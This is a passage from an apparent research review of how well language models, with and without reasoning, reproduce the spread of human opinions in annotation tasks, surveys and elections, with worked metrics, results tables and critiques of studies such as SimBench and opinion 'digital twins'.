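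The models matched people's typical ratings fairly well when people found the outcome very likely or very unlikely. They matched much less well when people's typical ratings fell in the middle, and they rarely gave middling ratings themselves. The models' ratings also varied far less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 pairs, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's.

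The researchers tried to make the models' answers vary more on a sample of 30 pairs. At higher temperatures, some models produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Asking models to answer as different characters had little effect. Combining the ratings of all eight models across the full dataset brought them closer to people's ratings, but not as close as a new group's ratings were to the original group's.

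Raising reasoning effort from low to high also didn't significantly change any model's median rating on any of the 30 sampled pairs. But reasoning was on in both conditions, and Kamath and colleagues included no direct-answer models, so the study can't show whether reasoning made the ratings narrow.

The traces were nevertheless longer on pairs where people's ratings varied more. The correlation was 0.50 for Gemini 3 and at least 0.30 for most of the other models. Trace length correlated much more weakly with how long people took to answer, at most 0.25 (for Qwen3). Of the 100 traces the researchers read, 90 included alternative outcomes. Kimi K2's trace about a flat bicycle tyre, for example, listed the possibilities that the owner might pump it up, replace the tube or take it to a shop. The traces therefore contain signs of uncertainty that are mostly absent from the models' ratings.

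A narrow set of ratings isn't always a failure, though, because thirty runs of a model come from the same weights and lack the different experiences that thirty people bring to a question. A model that answers 70 every time may have made a sensible estimate of how likely the outcome is. It would be wrong only if it predicted that everyone would answer 70, and Kamath and colleagues did not ask for that prediction.

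### Using a trace to predict or to decide

The three studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps a model reflect human variation, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | The model's estimate of how people split | Ordinary models, with and without prompted reasoning | Better than direct answers on random items, about equal on divisive ones |
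| Chen and colleagues | The probability the model gives each answer | The same model before its trace | Usually slightly closer to people |
| Kamath and colleagues | The model's own rating, repeated 30 times | People's ratings | Much narrower than people's |

Reasoning may bring up information about disagreement that the final answer uses only when the task calls for it. In most ProbCOPA traces, the models considered alternatives and then gave a single rating, because that was all they were asked for. Chain-of-thought prompting helped Ni and colleagues' RLHF models when the final answer was itself a share, so the models could report the disagreement they had found. Their reasoning models had the same opportunity but, judging by the 40 posts, R1 often used its trace to work out the correct label instead of how people would vary.

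No study has tested this reading directly. An experimenter could ask one model, with thinking on and off, to answer each item and to predict how 100 people would split on it. If thinking made the model's own answers more uniform but its predicted shares more accurate, the apparent conflict would disappear. If thinking also pushed the predicted shares toward 0% or 100%, the model would have a real problem reasoning about other people.

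A team that labels posts with a reasoning model could already send the posts with the longest traces to several human annotators. With a correlation of 0.50 or less between trace length and disagreement, this would miss many divisive posts, and some long traces would reflect hard wording instead of disagreement. The team would also need to check the relationship on its own data, because ProbCOPA is about everyday cause and effect, not hate speech or politics.

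## Matching the spread of opinion in surveys

Opinion surveys directly cover contested subjects such as immigration, religion or the role of government. Because they have hundreds or thousands of respondents, they also measure the share of people who give each answer much more precisely than a small panel of annotators can.

### Whose answers, and how to get them

To compare a model with a survey, a researcher must first pick a population. A question on whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union could be put to all Belgians, to Belgians over 65, or to one respondent at a time. A persona prompt then tells the model whose answer to give. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "Imagine you are" followed by a single trait, such as a religion or an income level. *Survey Response Generation*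 (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) described each real respondent by several traits, asked the model to predict that person's answer as a political scientist would, and added up the predictions.

The researcher also has to choose whether to sample many answers from the model, ask it to state the distribution (a verbalized distribution) or, with open models, read the probability of each option as the first token of the reply. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), first-token probabilities tend to pile up on one or two options, and verbalized distributions match the shape of human opinion more closely. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark by Meister and colleagues as showing that models are generally more accurate when they report a population's opinions than when they reproduce them through sampled answers.

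### Distance on a five-point scale

Suppose that $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's share. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

It gives the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the survey. Wasserstein distance also counts how far they would have to move. For $K$ ordered options one step apart, it is

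$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares that choose option $k$ or any option below it. The table compares two imaginary models with a survey.

| Answer | People | Model that always picks the middle | Model that spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 2, disagree | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 3, neither | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 4, agree | 20% | 0% | 20% |
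| 5, strongly agree | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| **Mean answer** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total variation** | | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Wasserstein** | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For the first model, 60% of the answers have to move: 40% of all answers move one step and 20% move two, so the average move per answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 steps. All three distributions have a mean of 3, so a study that reported only the average position would rate both models as perfect, even though one of them leaves out everyone with an opinion.

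Total variation and Wasserstein distance can give different results. If 10% of respondents strongly agree and a model puts that 10% under "agree" instead, both distances are 0.1. If it puts them four steps away, under "strongly disagree", total variation is still 0.1 but Wasserstein distance is 0.4. Wasserstein distance therefore suits ordered scales, while total variation suits options without an order, such as political parties.

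The evenly spread model does fairly well without using any information about the question. In a real comparison, *Speak vs. Know* found that Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in how closely its opinions matched the verbalized distributions of OLMo-3.1-32B, because Mongolian opinion in the survey was nearly uniform. A good match may therefore show only that both distributions are flat, so a benchmark should report the score an even spread would get.

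Small samples cause the opposite problem, so a study that samples a model five times per question will make it look less representative than it is. Even five real respondents drawn at random from the population in the table would have an average total variation distance of about 0.33, which is worse than the even spread. With 100 respondents, the average falls to about 0.08.

### Why reasoning can narrow sampled answers

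A reasoning model writes a trace $z$ before its answer $y$, so its answer to a question $x$ has the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

By the end of a trace, the model has usually reached a conclusion, so the probability it gives each answer, $P(y \mid x, z)$, is close to 0 or 1. Nearly all the variety in its answers then comes from differences between traces. If 60% of the traces conclude yes, about 60% of the sampled answers will be yes. Reasoning therefore narrows the spread only if the traces agree with each other more than answers given without reasoning would.

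Research on how people answer surveys suggests why longer reasoning might make a model's answers more uniform. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an account by Zaller and Feldman in which a person's answer is an average over the considerations that happen to come to mind, so the same person may answer differently next week. Suppose that 60% of the considerations a model might think of favour yes, and that it draws them independently. If it answers from a single consideration, it says yes 60% of the time. If it draws nine and follows the majority, it says yes 73% of the time, and if it draws 25, it says yes 85% of the time. The answers become more uniform even though the balance of considerations hasn't changed. Considerations in real traces aren't drawn independently, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

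The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models worse at matching people's answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) simulated shopping decisions and found that models matched people's answers less well when prompted to reason explicitly. The paper suggests this is because a reasoning trace commits the model to a single justification. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference between direct and chain-of-thought prompts. Both tended to produce one viewpoint, whatever demographic details the prompt contained.

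*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), by contrast, found that thinking brought the variance of models' answers closer to the human level. It compared the same models with thinking on and off as they predicted the answers of individual survey respondents. For Gemma 4, the ratio of model variance to human variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93 with thinking on. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points across the models.

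These results may be compatible, because variety can come from different personas or from repeated answers to the same prompt. A model that reasons may make more use of the details about each respondent, so its predictions would vary more from person to person, but its repeated answers for any one person could still become more uniform. Measuring both kinds of variance with thinking on and off would test this explanation.

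There is little evidence from recent frontier models. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the effort setting of Claude Opus 5 changed how often it reasoned but not how concentrated its forced choices were. However, the model reasoned before only 21.8% of its answers even at maximum effort, so a real effect of reasoning could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Twenty datasets in one benchmark

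*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of added reasoning. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, the Moral Machine's dilemmas, personality questionnaires and gambling choices. The 45 models had to predict how a described group of people answered. Most of the test cases come from two sets, one with 7,167 cases about broad populations and one with 6,343 about groups with a particular trait, such as an age range.

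The score compares a model's distance from the human answers with that of an even spread $u$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(p,q)}{\text{TV}(p,u)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In the five-point example, the model that always picks the middle would score −200. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly.

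Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even spread of answers. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Models predicted stated opinions best and did worse on choices, including moral dilemmas. Results on political surveys may therefore overstate how well a model predicts what people would do in a trolley problem.

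Hu and colleagues tested the effect of extra reasoning in four models:

| Model | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low → high reasoning effort | 27.8 → 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off → budget of 4,000 tokens | 40.8 → 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer → chain-of-thought prompt | 34.6 → 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer → chain-of-thought prompt | 32.9 → 33.2 |

No change exceeds 1.5 points. By comparison, the score rose from about 0 to 28 between the smallest and largest instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning is too rational for the task, because people often answer by rule of thumb. Their chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to consider different perspectives within the group, so the lack of improvement isn't due to a prompt that left out disagreement.

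All four models stated percentages, so the experiment tests how well they estimate people's opinions. It can't show whether reasoning makes a model's own answers vary less when a question is repeated. The Claude comparison is the cleanest of the four because it used the same model with and without reasoning, and the direct prompt forbade explanations or intermediate steps.

### Opposite effects on consensus and disagreement

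Another SimBench finding illustrates how an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. On questions with broad agreement, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of about 76 to 24. The five-point example has an entropy of 0.91, so instruction tuning would, on average, worsen predictions for such a question.

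A statistical decomposition attributed a gain of 6.5 points to a direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to less varied predictions. Part of the pattern may come from the method, since Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models for percentages. They did this because token probabilities from tuned models gave much worse results, but it means the two groups differ in more than their training. A base model with flat predictions would also do well on divisive questions without identifying them as divisive.

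Hu and colleagues did not break down the reasoning results by disagreement in this way. Extra reasoning might improve predictions where people agree and worsen them where people differ, with little effect on the average. Ni and colleagues' annotator results are weak evidence of this pattern, since their reasoning models beat direct answers on random items but not on divisive ones. Sorting the existing SimBench answers by entropy would be an easy way to check.

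Across eight models, SimBench scores also correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects (0.94), than with scores on a set of competition mathematics problems (0.48). If RLVR mainly improves mathematics, this difference might explain why reasoning adds little here. But with eight models, the true correlation with mathematics could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the difference is only suggestive.

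### Predicting votes in the United States and Germany

Ahnert and colleagues studied political attitudes in more detail, using 32 million simulated answers. They covered vote choice in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, plus seven questions about social change from a 2021 American survey. The 2025 election helps check for memorization, because its results probably weren't in the models' training data. Ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families answered in eight ways.

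The table compares three of these methods with reading first-token probabilities. Each figure is the change in distance from the human answers, averaged over groups such as women or residents of one state, so a negative number is an improvement. The last row uses Wasserstein distance because its answers are ordered, and the other rows use total variation.

| Survey | One choice | Short reasoning, then one choice | Stated probabilities |
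|---|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | +0.045 | +0.061 | −0.028 |
| German vote, 2017 | −0.165 | −0.197 | −0.219 |
| German vote, 2025 | −0.287 | −0.312 | −0.296 |
| US social change, 2021 | +0.012 | −0.010 | −0.016 |

Stated probabilities gave the best match in three of the four rows. To see why, suppose that 95 of 100 strong Democrats voted for Clinton in 2016 and the other five voted for Trump. A model that gives only its best guess for each person predicts Clinton every time and is right 95 times, but the simulated group contains no Trump voters. A model that states a 95% chance of Clinton for each person has the same best guess and also reproduces the group's 95-to-5 split. Ahnert and colleagues found real respondents like those five, including a strong Democrat in California whose vote for Trump could not reasonably have been predicted from the person's description.

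Short reasoning before the choice brought group results closer to the survey in three of the four cases, but it made predictions for individuals slightly less accurate in all three elections. Reasoning may add some variation that improves the group totals but doesn't match how individuals actually differ. The differences are small, and Ahnert and colleagues did not test them against each other.

They also ran Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B with their trained reasoning phase switched on. This did not consistently improve the match with groups and sometimes worsened it. For the 2025 German election, it worsened the 8B model's match even with the method that otherwise worked best for that model. The test covers only two models from one family, and only the reasoning traces they write by default. Reasoning might help more if the prompt asked the model to work out how opinion varies within a group.

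### A small model gains and a large one exaggerates

The effect of reasoning may depend on how capable the model is. Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from a survey about science and health (the Wellcome Global Monitor), American opinion polls (OpinionQA) and the World Values Survey. They measured alignment as $1 - W/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of options, and reported it as a percentage. (The paper's formula has the brackets in a different place, but only this version gives the paper's stated range of 0 to 1.) High scores are easy to get on this scale. In the five-point example, the model that always picks the middle scores 80% and the one that spreads evenly scores 90%.

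They compared chain-of-thought prompting with ordinary prompting in two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B. The table shows alignment for verbalized distributions, with and without a demographic group in the prompt.

| Model and survey | No group named, direct → chain of thought | Group named, direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, science and health | 89.3 → 88.8 | 89.0 → 79.7 |
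| Claude, American opinion | 91.7 → 89.9 | 91.9 → 80.3 |
| Claude, world values | 75.2 → 80.3 | 75.6 → 79.7 |
| OLMo, science and health | 59.8 → 86.1 | 69.8 → 81.8 |
| OLMo, American opinion | 65.4 → 85.2 | 68.5 → 82.9 |
| OLMo, world values | 86.6 → 86.5 | 86.0 → 85.7 |

OLMo gained 12 to 26 points on the two surveys where its direct answers were poor, and lost almost nothing on the third. Claude gained four to five points on the world values survey. On the other surveys, it lost about ten points when the prompt named a group and less than two when it didn't.

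Some of Claude's traces suggest a cause. On a question about how much people know about science, Claude noted in one trace that men generally report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women do. The observation is fair, but the distribution Claude then gave was more skewed than the real answers. Kambhatla and colleagues call this overthinking and expect it in other large reasoning models too. They base this explanation on reading some of the outputs and did not count how often overthinking occurred. OLMo may have improved simply because a small model needs some working space to write down a sensible set of percentages.

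SimBench offers some support for the idea that reasoning makes models exaggerate differences between groups. When the prompt named a demographic group instead of the general population, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 3.1 points with thinking off and by 4.6 with it on. DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3 points and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.8, although R1 still had the higher overall score. The larger losses could also come from other kinds of error. Researchers could check by measuring whether the models predict a wider gap between two groups, such as men and women, than really exists.

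Sampled answers did much worse than verbalized ones in this study. When no group was named, Claude's sampled answers averaged 61.0%, compared with 85.4% for the percentages it stated. Kambhatla and colleagues drew only five answers per question, but the noise from such a small sample explains only part of the gap. In the five-point example, five answers drawn at random from the real population would still score about 85%.

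A simple correction based on human data was more reliable than reasoning. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that moves a model's stated shares closer to real survey answers, then applied it to new questions. It improved alignment in about 95% of settings and often needed no more than ten example distributions. For Claude with a named group, it gave 89.3%, 91.6% and 81.7% on the three surveys, better than chain of thought on all of them. The corrected predictions also differed less between groups, further evidence that the original predictions exaggerated those differences.

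### Asking for many viewpoints

If one line of reasoning tends to settle on one view, a model can instead generate several views separately and average them. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public statistics to divide each country into groups by traits such as age, gender, education and religion. A model wrote several perspectives for each group, and a second model predicted an answer distribution from each perspective. For the question about Germany's influence, the first model wrote three perspectives for Belgian men of working age with a degree and no religion: that Germany had too much influence, too little, and about the right amount.

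They compared this method with a direct prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt that asked the model to consider multiple viewpoints. The test used 28,763 combinations of question and country. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey, where lower is better.

| Model | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Many perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.287 |
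| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.481 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.423 | 0.276 |

Chain of thought was worse than the direct prompt for three of the four models and about equal for Qwen2.5. On a smaller set of questions about health and the environment, it was worse for all four. Telling the models to consider several viewpoints was evidently not enough to make their final answers reflect those viewpoints. These models gave their answers as token probabilities instead of stated percentages, so the result fits the idea that a model settles on an answer in its trace before giving it. The difference in answer format also helps explain why OLMo, which stated percentages, could benefit from the same kind of prompt.

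The size of the gain from using many perspectives is less certain. Wu and colleagues report estimating the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. If they applied this to the shares they compared with the survey, a model's 60-to-40 preference would become about 98 to 2. Any single prediction would then look nearly unanimous, and averaging dozens of them would restore some of the lost spread. This problem would affect both the direct and chain-of-thought prompts, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

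Wu and colleagues do have evidence that the perspectives are informative. They could calculate the actual answers for a large share of the groups from survey records, and using several perspectives per group instead of one brought the predictions about 30% closer to those answers. Oddly, the method worked best when every group counted equally, whatever its size. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, which may explain this, but the best-scoring version still doesn't reflect each group's actual share of the population.

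### When a model should mirror the public

A model should match the public when the user wants to know what the public thinks. A campaign may want to forecast a referendum, and a survey team may want to test a questionnaire or fill in missing answers. For these uses, the model has to include views that its developer would never want it to hold, because a simulated electorate without conspiracy theorists would give the wrong forecast. Hu and colleagues found that on conspiracy beliefs and manipulative personality traits, even the best models often did worse than a baseline that spread answers equally across the options. They suspect that training models to be agreeable makes such people harder to simulate.

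Advising one person is a different task from matching the spread of opinion. Wu and colleagues mention vaccination, where attitudes vary with religion and trust in institutions even when the medical evidence is clear. A health department planning a campaign needs to know those attitudes, but a parent asking whether to vaccinate a child needs the evidence. A model that sampled its answers to match the public would advise some parents against vaccination for reasons unrelated to their child.

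The case for representativeness is stronger on questions of value, which evidence cannot settle. A company has no obvious authority to choose one side of the abortion debate for millions of users. A model that matched the public's division of opinion would follow a standard the company did not invent, and would at least not push everyone in the same direction.

This argument has several problems. Popularity isn't a moral reason, and a model that had matched opinion in earlier centuries would have defended slavery in many of its answers. The company would still have to choose which population to match. And each user would see only one answer sampled from the range of opinion, so two people who ask whether to report a colleague's minor fraud could get opposite advice.

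A reply can meet the concern about authority without picking an answer at random, by explaining the main positions and, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, stating the support for each. If reasoning makes a model's repeated answers more uniform, the model is worse at simulating an electorate but may be a better adviser, because people with the same problem should usually get the same advice. Uniform answers are a defect in an adviser too if they hide a reasonable alternative.

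### Groups as stereotypes

Even when simulation is the right aim, persona prompts can misrepresent the people they describe. A prompt that names only a religion can lead the model to treat religion as the cause of every answer. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that this reduces people to a category, and they prefer distributions to single answers partly because members of a group disagree. In SimBench, scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious a group was, compared with 1.2 points for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the loss is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

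Adding more traits doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu and colleagues had a model remove combinations of traits that it rated implausible, such as an ethnicity and a religion that rarely occur together in a country. They acknowledge that this can exclude real minorities. Reasoning may add to the risk by giving a stereotype a plausible justification, as in the trace about men, women and science. A reader could reasonably find that trace convincing, because its general claim may be true even though the predicted gap was too large.

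Hu and colleagues point out that when simulations replace people, marginalized communities could lose the chance to influence decisions about their own lives. Ahnert and colleagues raise a privacy concern, because people who deliberately decline surveys may not want a model to answer for them.

Simulation is most tempting where real surveys are scarce, but without surveys nobody can check the results. Wu and colleagues could not verify their group predictions in 17 countries because no public survey records were available. A team that wants to simulate such a population could first interview a small sample of it. Kambhatla and colleagues' results suggest that even a few real distributions can correct much of a model's average error, though the correction improved predictions for some groups and worsened them for others.

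## Training models to reason toward human opinions

Most of the reasoning models compared so far learned to reason on mathematics and code, where each problem has one correct answer. When such a model represents people's opinions poorly, the cause could be reasoning itself or the rewards used to train it. Ni and colleagues suspected the rewards when their reasoning models did poorly on items that divided annotators, but they couldn't confirm this by comparing finished models. Other researchers have trained models to reason about people's opinions instead.

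A complete test would train four versions of one model on the same opinions. Two would learn by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example replies, and two by reinforcement learning. In each pair, one version would reason before answering and the other would answer directly. If reasoning makes models represent people worse, both reasoning versions should do worse, and if the reward is the cause, both reinforcement-learning versions should. Most studies train only some of these four versions.

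### Rewarding a match with one person's answer

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained models to act as the "digital twin" of a single voter, candidate or party. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. For each survey question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of eight replies, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
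2. A program gives each reply a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average replies more likely and the tokens in below-average replies less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each reply $i$ an advantage, where $r_i$ is its reward:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose the respondent said yes and five of the model's eight replies say yes. Each matching reply gets a reward of 1 and each of the others gets 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each matching reply has an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others has an advantage of −1.29. If all eight replies match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

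Berdoz and colleagues' full reward adds two smaller terms:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for the respondent's answer and 0 for any other. $R_{\text{format}}$ counts up to four correctly placed tags, and $R_{\text{length}}$ subtracts one for each token by which the trace misses a target length. A trace that misses by 100 tokens loses as much reward as a wrong answer.

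The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons resemble the person's own. The twin of a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, an argument that Berdoz and colleagues consider unlikely in that debate. Another twin's trace about same-sex marriage went off topic and called for prostitution-free areas.

### Candidates, parties and voters

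The researchers trained a separate model for each person or party. The prompt named only the country, so each model could learn about its person or party only from the answers in its training data.

| Data | Twins | Training questions | Test questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss voting-advice site, 2023 | 18 candidates from six parties | 48 | 12 | Yes, no |
| German voting-advice site, 2021–2025 | 6 parties | 646 to 760 | 30, from a different questionnaire | Yes, neutral, no |
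| American election survey, 2020 | 21 voters, from very liberal to very conservative | 67 | 12 | Yes, neutral, no |

Some models were fine-tuned on example arguments before GRPO. For the Swiss and American questions, a larger Llama model wrote arguments for both sides. The next table gives macro-F1, which scores each possible answer on both missed and false predictions, then averages those scores. A rare answer counts as much as a common one, so a twin that never predicts "neutral" loses a third of the available score. Each cell shows the results for fine-tuning alone, GRPO alone, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

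| Model | Swiss | German | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 / 55.1 / 66.9 | 49.0 / 37.3 / 52.5 | 42.8 / 34.6 / 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 / 60.6 / 65.1 | 42.9 / 31.4 / 49.4 | 35.1 / 31.5 / 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6 / 60.6 / 70.7 | 51.9 / 51.0 / 53.2 | 39.2 / 43.8 / 45.4 |

Adding GRPO to fine-tuning raised the score in eight of nine cases, and the average gain across all nine was 3.3 points. GRPO alone did worse than fine-tuning alone in eight of the nine. A model that starts without useful examples has to find matching answers by trial and error, and it has few chances to do so with only 48 or 67 questions.

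The paper's title credits reasoning for the improvement, but its fine-tuned models also write out their reasoning, so the gain comes from adding GRPO to a model that already reasons. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, since the combined method used both stages, each lasting 800 steps. Testing the title's claim would require otherwise identical models that learned the same answers without any reasoning.

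The gains are also small in absolute terms. Llama's accuracy on the Swiss test rose from 67.2% to 70.5%, or about seven of the 216 answers. Berdoz and colleagues' significance tests measure the variation between eight runs on the same people and questions, so they can't show whether the gain would hold for other candidates.

Earlier training in reasoning gave no consistent advantage. Qwen3 and Magistral had already been trained to reason and Llama had not, yet Llama scored higher than Qwen3 on all three datasets. Magistral scored highest, but it is three times as large as either of the others.

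### Neutral answers and right-leaning profiles

On the American survey, the twins were worst at predicting "neutral". Excluding neutral answers raised the accuracy of the fully trained Llama twins from 59.2% to 71.4%. "Neutral" is hard to learn because it covers people who are unsure, people who would rather not say and people with a real middle position. The researchers also converted some other replies, such as "about half the time", to "neutral". When they used a conversion that produced fewer neutral answers, Llama's macro-F1 rose from 40.7 to 45.3.

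The twins also predicted right-leaning people less well. This was partly because conservative voters in the sample gave more neutral answers, but a gap remained after the researchers removed those answers. The Swiss data have no neutral option, and left-wing candidates were still the easiest to predict.

To test whether the model's own political leaning was responsible, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss answer, which turns a right-wing profile into a roughly left-wing one, and trained new Llama twins. If the model found left-wing answers easier, the two groups should have swapped scores. The left-wing candidates did fall to about the right's original level, but the right-wing candidates improved without reaching the left's. The researchers suggest that left-wing profiles may be inherently easier to model. That can't be the whole explanation either, because a reversed left-wing profile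 is just as orderly as the original, and its score still fell. With six candidates in each group, the safest reading is that several causes and some chance contributed.

The Swiss twins also ended up nearer the political centre than the candidates they imitated. Prediction errors alone would have this effect, since a wrong answer from a left-wing candidate's twin is usually more right-wing. Errors would not explain why the twins became more conservative on average.

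### Why matching one person is not matching a population

A perfect twin always answers as one person would. Representing a city would require a twin for each member of a representative sample, which Berdoz and colleagues say would currently cost too much. Three candidates from each party are not such a sample, because parties differ in size and candidates differ from voters.

Individual errors may not cancel, even with many twins. Suppose 60% of residents would vote yes and every twin matches its resident's vote 70% of the time. The simulated vote is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% yes. If the twins of yes-voters are right 80% of the time and the twins of no-voters only 55%, it is 66% yes. Uneven accuracy between left and right would distort a simulated vote in this way.

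Training a single model on everybody's answers takes fewer resources, but the model learns to ignore the minority if it is rewarded for matching randomly chosen residents. As in the car-free streets example, it matches them most often by always giving the majority's answer. This happens whether or not the model reasons first.

### Answering from a stated point of view

A single model could instead learn to take on whichever perspective the prompt names, an ability called steerable pluralism. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares ways of training Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to do this. In the moral task, which uses the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, the model is given a scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life. It then classifies the value as supporting the act, opposing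 it or doing neither. In the opinion task, the model predicts how a named group, such as liberals, most commonly answered an American survey question.

They fine-tuned some models on answers alone and others on answers with reasoning written by people or by GPT-4.1 Mini. For RLVR, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no reward for format or reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

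| Method | Moral task, Llama / Qwen | Opinion task, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 62.4 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 77.1 / 78.8 | 67.7 / 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written reasoning | 78.7 / 79.4 | no human reasoning available |
| Fine-tuning on model-written reasoning | 76.9 / 76.1 | 65.8 / 66.1 |
| RLVR | 81.1 / 81.3 | 72.3 / 70.2 |

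RLVR came first in every column. With Llama, it matched the other fine-tuning results using only 10 to 20% of the training examples on the moral task and 25 to 30% on the opinion task.

Unlike the twins, these models have a counterpart that learned the same answers without reasoning. Imitating model-written reasoning was slightly worse than learning the answers directly, and imitating human reasoning was slightly better, so adding reasoning text alone explains little of RLVR's advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to direct answers, so the advantage could come from the reward alone or from combining it with reasoning. Still, RLVR made the models better at identifying a group's view when that view was the rewarded answer, which counts against the idea that RLVR always makes models represent people badly.

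But this training treats a group's most common answer as the group's view. If 55% of liberals choose one option, the model earns its reward only for that option, even though 45% chose something else. Better steering on this measure could therefore make a model portray each group in a more stereotyped way.

To test faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the scenario and the trace, but not the perspective, and asked it to infer the answer. Claude recovered the RLVR model's answer in 77.3% of moral cases and 70.3% of opinion cases. For the model fine-tuned on model-written reasoning, the figures were 89.6% and 94.6%. The researchers read 20 of the RLVR traces from which Claude had inferred the wrong answer, and found that all of them contained several viewpoints, with phrases such as "on the other hand". They conclude that RLVR encourages pluralistic reasoning, which makes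 the final answer harder to infer.

This is a plausible account of some failures, but the researchers read only failed traces, so they can't tell whether the successful ones considered fewer views. The untrained Llama model scored almost the same on the moral task (77.1%), so RLVR may have added little there. The test also measures how clearly a trace points to an answer, so a trace could pass by stating a conclusion the model had reached for other reasons.

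An automated filter flagged 10.1% of the RLVR model's traces on the moral task as offensive, up from 7.8% before training. It flagged 0.15% of the model's traces on the opinion task. Nearly all the flags on the moral task were for violence, and some may reflect the scenarios rather than the model's attitude toward them.

### Rewarding a range of views

Developers can directly reward a model for including several views in a reply. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to list perspectives on a situation and then write a summary for the user. The list comes before the summary, as a reasoning trace comes before an answer, but here the reward depends on what the list contains.

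A small model compares sentence meanings to match each listed perspective with at most one perspective from a reference set. The reward has three parts: up to 1.5 for the share of reference perspectives covered, up to 0.3 for avoiding duplicates and up to 0.2 for format. For example, if there are five reference perspectives on a carbon tax and the model being trained lists four, two of them nearly identical, it covers three of the five. It gets 1.2 for coverage and 0.1 for uniqueness, but a repetition penalty cancels the format reward, so the total is 1.3. If it replaced the duplicate with a view that matched a fourth reference perspective, it would get the full 2.0.

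Without the uniqueness reward, the model's replies kept getting longer during training as it added text to match more references. But when uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the match with the references on five-perspective questions fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

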